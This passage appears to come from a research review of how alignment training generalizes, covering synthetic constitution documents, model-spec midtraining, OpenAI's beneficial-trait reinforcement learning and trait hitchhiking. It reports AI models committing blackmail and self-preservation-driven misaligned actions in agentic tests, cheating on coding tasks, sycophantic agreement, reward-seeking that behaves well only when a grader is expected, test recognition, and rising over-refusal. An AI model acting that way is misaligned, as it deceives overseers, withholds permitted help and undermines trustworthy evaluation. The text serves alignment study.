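If teaching a model reasons helps, teaching it the whole constitution may help too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, written in the style of ordinary pretraining text. A large set of these documents, with many positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories described how an AI character reached its decisions and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

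Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers, possibly because models learn most of their facts from documents and learn from chats mainly how to use them. A model might still memorize the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that recalled it better also committed blackmail less often, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved both recall and behavior. The models also described "Claude's" beliefs differently from their own, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did so.

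In runs with a small model, versions trained on the documents stayed ahead during later reinforcement learning of the version that had not seen them. The reinforcement learning environments all targeted harmlessness, so the result does not show that the benefits would survive long training on coding or other tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues then varied the environments, which had originally presented a harmful request or jailbreak with a short system prompt or none. The new versions kept the user's message but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for answering. Mixing these in produced a small but significant increase in how quickly the model improved on the agentic tests. Useful coverage may therefore depend partly on variety in the context around a request, which is easy to add, and a dataset can lack this variety even if its requests span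 every category of harm.

### Settling what narrow examples leave ambiguous

Narrow examples are often compatible with several lessons. A hundred refusals about drugs and weapons could teach a model to avoid helping with serious harm, to avoid anything illegal, or to avoid certain words. The SFT loss may be equally low in each case, and the examples don't determine which lesson the model should apply to a new request.

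Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to shape how a model generalizes from fine-tuning before the fine-tuning begins. A model spec describes how a model should behave. They added a stage after pretraining in which the model reads many synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning on examples then follows as usual.

One experiment used statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a taste for either affordable things or American things. One copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both were then fine-tuned on the same cheese conversations. The first model came to favor cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American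 positions on political questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference between the two models must come from the earlier documents.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to the kind of agentic test that Anthropic had used. Their spec on self-preservation explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations without tools. Combining the documents with this fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent.

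The conversations had a very different format from the test, but the spec directly addressed the motives that the test provokes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lessons can carry over from text to action, but weaker evidence that they carry over to failings nobody anticipated.

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples for a similar result. For Qwen3-32B, the reduction was about 60-fold without written reasoning and 10-fold with it. These figures count only the fine-tuning examples, not the documents. The advantage nearly disappeared for Qwen3-32B at the largest set sizes when the examples included reasoning.

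One of the researchers' experiments resembles the choice between coverage and quality. It compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer specs of equal length, one that explained the purpose of each rule and one that added many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misaligned actions, but explanations did more than subrules to reduce how often a model twisted its own rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 20 percent with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

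### Rewarding good conduct in a small part of training

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* tests whether reinforcement learning can have similarly broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations that call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots less than an hour before an important visit. The grader rewards a plan that avoids a risky update to the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain.

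These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently, covering areas such as deception, cheating on tasks and medical advice. Its gain was statistically significant on 30, and it did significantly worse on 3. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. On the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, the model did better on 14, but the average improvement was only 3.6 points.

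Further runs tested possible explanations:

- **Without health and science conversations**, the model still improved on health evaluations, so direct practice with medical questions cannot explain those gains.
- **With health conversations only**, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, significantly on 14, and got significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for honest behavior rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent.
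- **With the same conversations but a reward for general helpfulness**, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations. With the original reward, it improved on seven.

The last run separates the effect of the reward from that of the prompts. Adding 5 percent of varied, difficult situations had no detectable benefit by itself, and the improvement depended on how the grader scored the replies. Since the grader's criteria take the place of careful replies here, this result also favors quality.

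The health-only run shows transfer between subjects, but not necessarily between lessons. Rewarding a model for admitting doubt about a medical study teaches honesty, which a test of cheating on code also measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may share such features with the training data, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. By contrast, López-Ávila and colleagues taught a decision specific to politics, and most of the safety gain outside politics disappeared once they added benign examples. The two studies used very different models and methods, but together they suggest that a narrow set can have wide effects if it rewards a habit that applies elsewhere.

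Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. That is more than chance would produce but less than would be expected if one general disposition governed good behavior, so a model could well improve in one respect and not in another.

The trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations, where some of the increase is probably over-refusal. Refusals do not account for all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only prompts that both models had answered.

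The new behavior was fairly hard to dislodge. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, average scores on five health evaluations fell by 0.25 for the comparison model and 0.12 for the model trained on beneficial traits. Both responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice. The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which tends to cause misbehavior on other subjects. One score for general alignment fell by 0.36 in a model from before the reinforcement learning stage and by 0.08 in the model trained on beneficial traits. Unlike in the first test, the comparison model here had not gone through that stage, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

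Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, attempted a replication with open models and their own synthetic data. They reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker ones on two other models. They suspect that their data were not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. If the first explanation is right, developers need better examples as models improve, and data that once worked may stop being useful.

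### When good behavior does not spread

Anthropic's own researchers are less optimistic than the May results might suggest. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, but it comes from a team that investigates misbehavior in Anthropic's current models. *Teaching Claude Why* reports experiments mostly on older models, with datasets that the researchers had refined over many attempts. It is quite possible that the best datasets generalize well and typical ones do not.

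Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on all other subjects with only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Mixing these examples into the training data did not stop the bad behavior from spreading. Giving them enough weight to stop it made the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

A KL penalty on the same examples, like the one López-Ávila and colleagues used for benign prompts, worked better than six other methods. The examples thus gave more protection when used to keep the model close to its existing behavior than when used as replies to copy. The quality of the replies may be part of the reason, since the examples came from a preference dataset in which some preferred replies were better than the rejected ones but still not good.

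In a second experiment, the researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct, so the model always agreed. The model became better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it would not have given itself, including wrong answers about medicine and capital cities. Only examples of correcting users about divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong divisors; examples of correcting them about capital cities did not. The results varied considerably between runs, but they are a clear case of training on one subject failing to correct the same behavior on another.

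A toy version of the problem suggests that a few examples of each kind may be necessary. The same Gemma model learned a rule for coloring points, which it had to apply whenever it saw a trigger word from any of seven categories. The researchers then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, and accuracy in every other category dropped to zero. Adding training examples with one word from another category restored accuracy for little besides that word. Adding examples with five words from one category also improved accuracy in some categories that the additional data left out. If refusals behave similarly, a model might treat a single example of each kind of request as an isolated exception and need several to learn a rule.

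### Why more varied reinforcement learning may favor reward-seeking

The divisor experiment used SFT, but reinforcement learning can also spread behavior that nobody intended to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ score how strongly a reply shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

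$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

Suppose 40 percent of a model's replies are curt. The reward ignores tone, but curt replies score well for other reasons, and a training step makes each one 1.2 times as likely. The covariance between whether a reply is curt and the factor by which its probability changes is 0.08, so the share of curt replies rises by 8 percentage points, to 48 percent.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. A dataset in which refusals coincide with some irrelevant feature could have a similar effect.

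Which traits spread also depends on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as figuring out what the grader rewards and doing that.

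Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 training updates evenly over a set of environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment gets reinforced 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but only ten times if there are 1,000. A habit that earns reward everywhere gets reinforced 10,000 times in both cases, provided that learning in one environment carries over to the rest. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it is at the start.

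Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score highly and acts on the answer. A reward-seeking model may do exactly what its designers wanted. In safety training, it might refuse a harmful request because it expects a grader to punish compliance. Its refusals would look correct on every test in which it expects a grader, so adding more such tests would not expose the reward-seeking.

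This prediction is a reason not to treat variety as always good, but the objection is limited because honesty and care also work in many environments. Variety could therefore favor them too, if graders consistently reward them. The gains from OpenAI's beneficial-trait training, which covered 12 domains, are consistent with this. The model may instead have become better at predicting what graders reward, but its improvement on evaluations drawn from real traffic makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

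Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader and users had different preferences. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

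### The case for broader safety data

Supporters of broader safety data argue that developers should train a model directly on decisions completely unlike a chatbot's, rather than hope that good conduct learned as a chatbot extends to them. These decisions include whether to evade human control, how to use unexpected power, and how to reason about one's own goals. Supporters would also vary details that should not affect the answer, such as setting, length and format. Drone research offers a precedent for this variation. A controller trained only in simulated rooms learned to fly in real ones after researchers widely varied the simulated colors, lighting and furniture.

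Evidence from language models gives both proposals some support. Anthropic's unused tools helped even though they changed only the context of a request. OpenAI's 5 percent share suggests the additional data need not displace much other training. The failures with divisors and trigger words also favor breadth, because in both cases the missing behavior appeared only after the researchers added data on the right subject or more related data.

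Only some ways of broadening the data risk encouraging reward-seeking. SFT and training on synthetic documents use no reward, so a developer can use them to cover more situations without giving the model practice at pleasing graders. With reinforcement learning, wider coverage makes grading mistakes more harmful, because a model that gains from exploiting graders in many environments learns to exploit them as a general strategy.

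A harder problem is deciding what breadth means. Researchers can deliberately vary a visual detail such as the color of a wall, but no one has a reliable list of the ways two ethical situations can differ. A training set can therefore cover many subjects and still omit a distinction that matters. For example, if every example of honesty involves an answer that someone can check, a model might learn to be honest only in those cases, because the examples are consistent with both that rule and honesty in general.

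Broad safety data can also conflict with the rest of training. If most of the training teaches a model to pursue goals relentlessly, and a small part teaches it to say that it would never seek power, a capable model may learn to treat that statement as false. Supporters of broader data acknowledge this danger and recommend making safety training consistent with the rest of the model's training.

Unusual scenarios can look artificial, and a model that recognizes them as tests may learn to behave well only in tests. Some critics of broader data believe this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on a kind of situation also makes that situation less useful for testing. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. The company kept such scenarios out of training for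 later models so that the test could still measure their behavior in a situation absent from their safety data.
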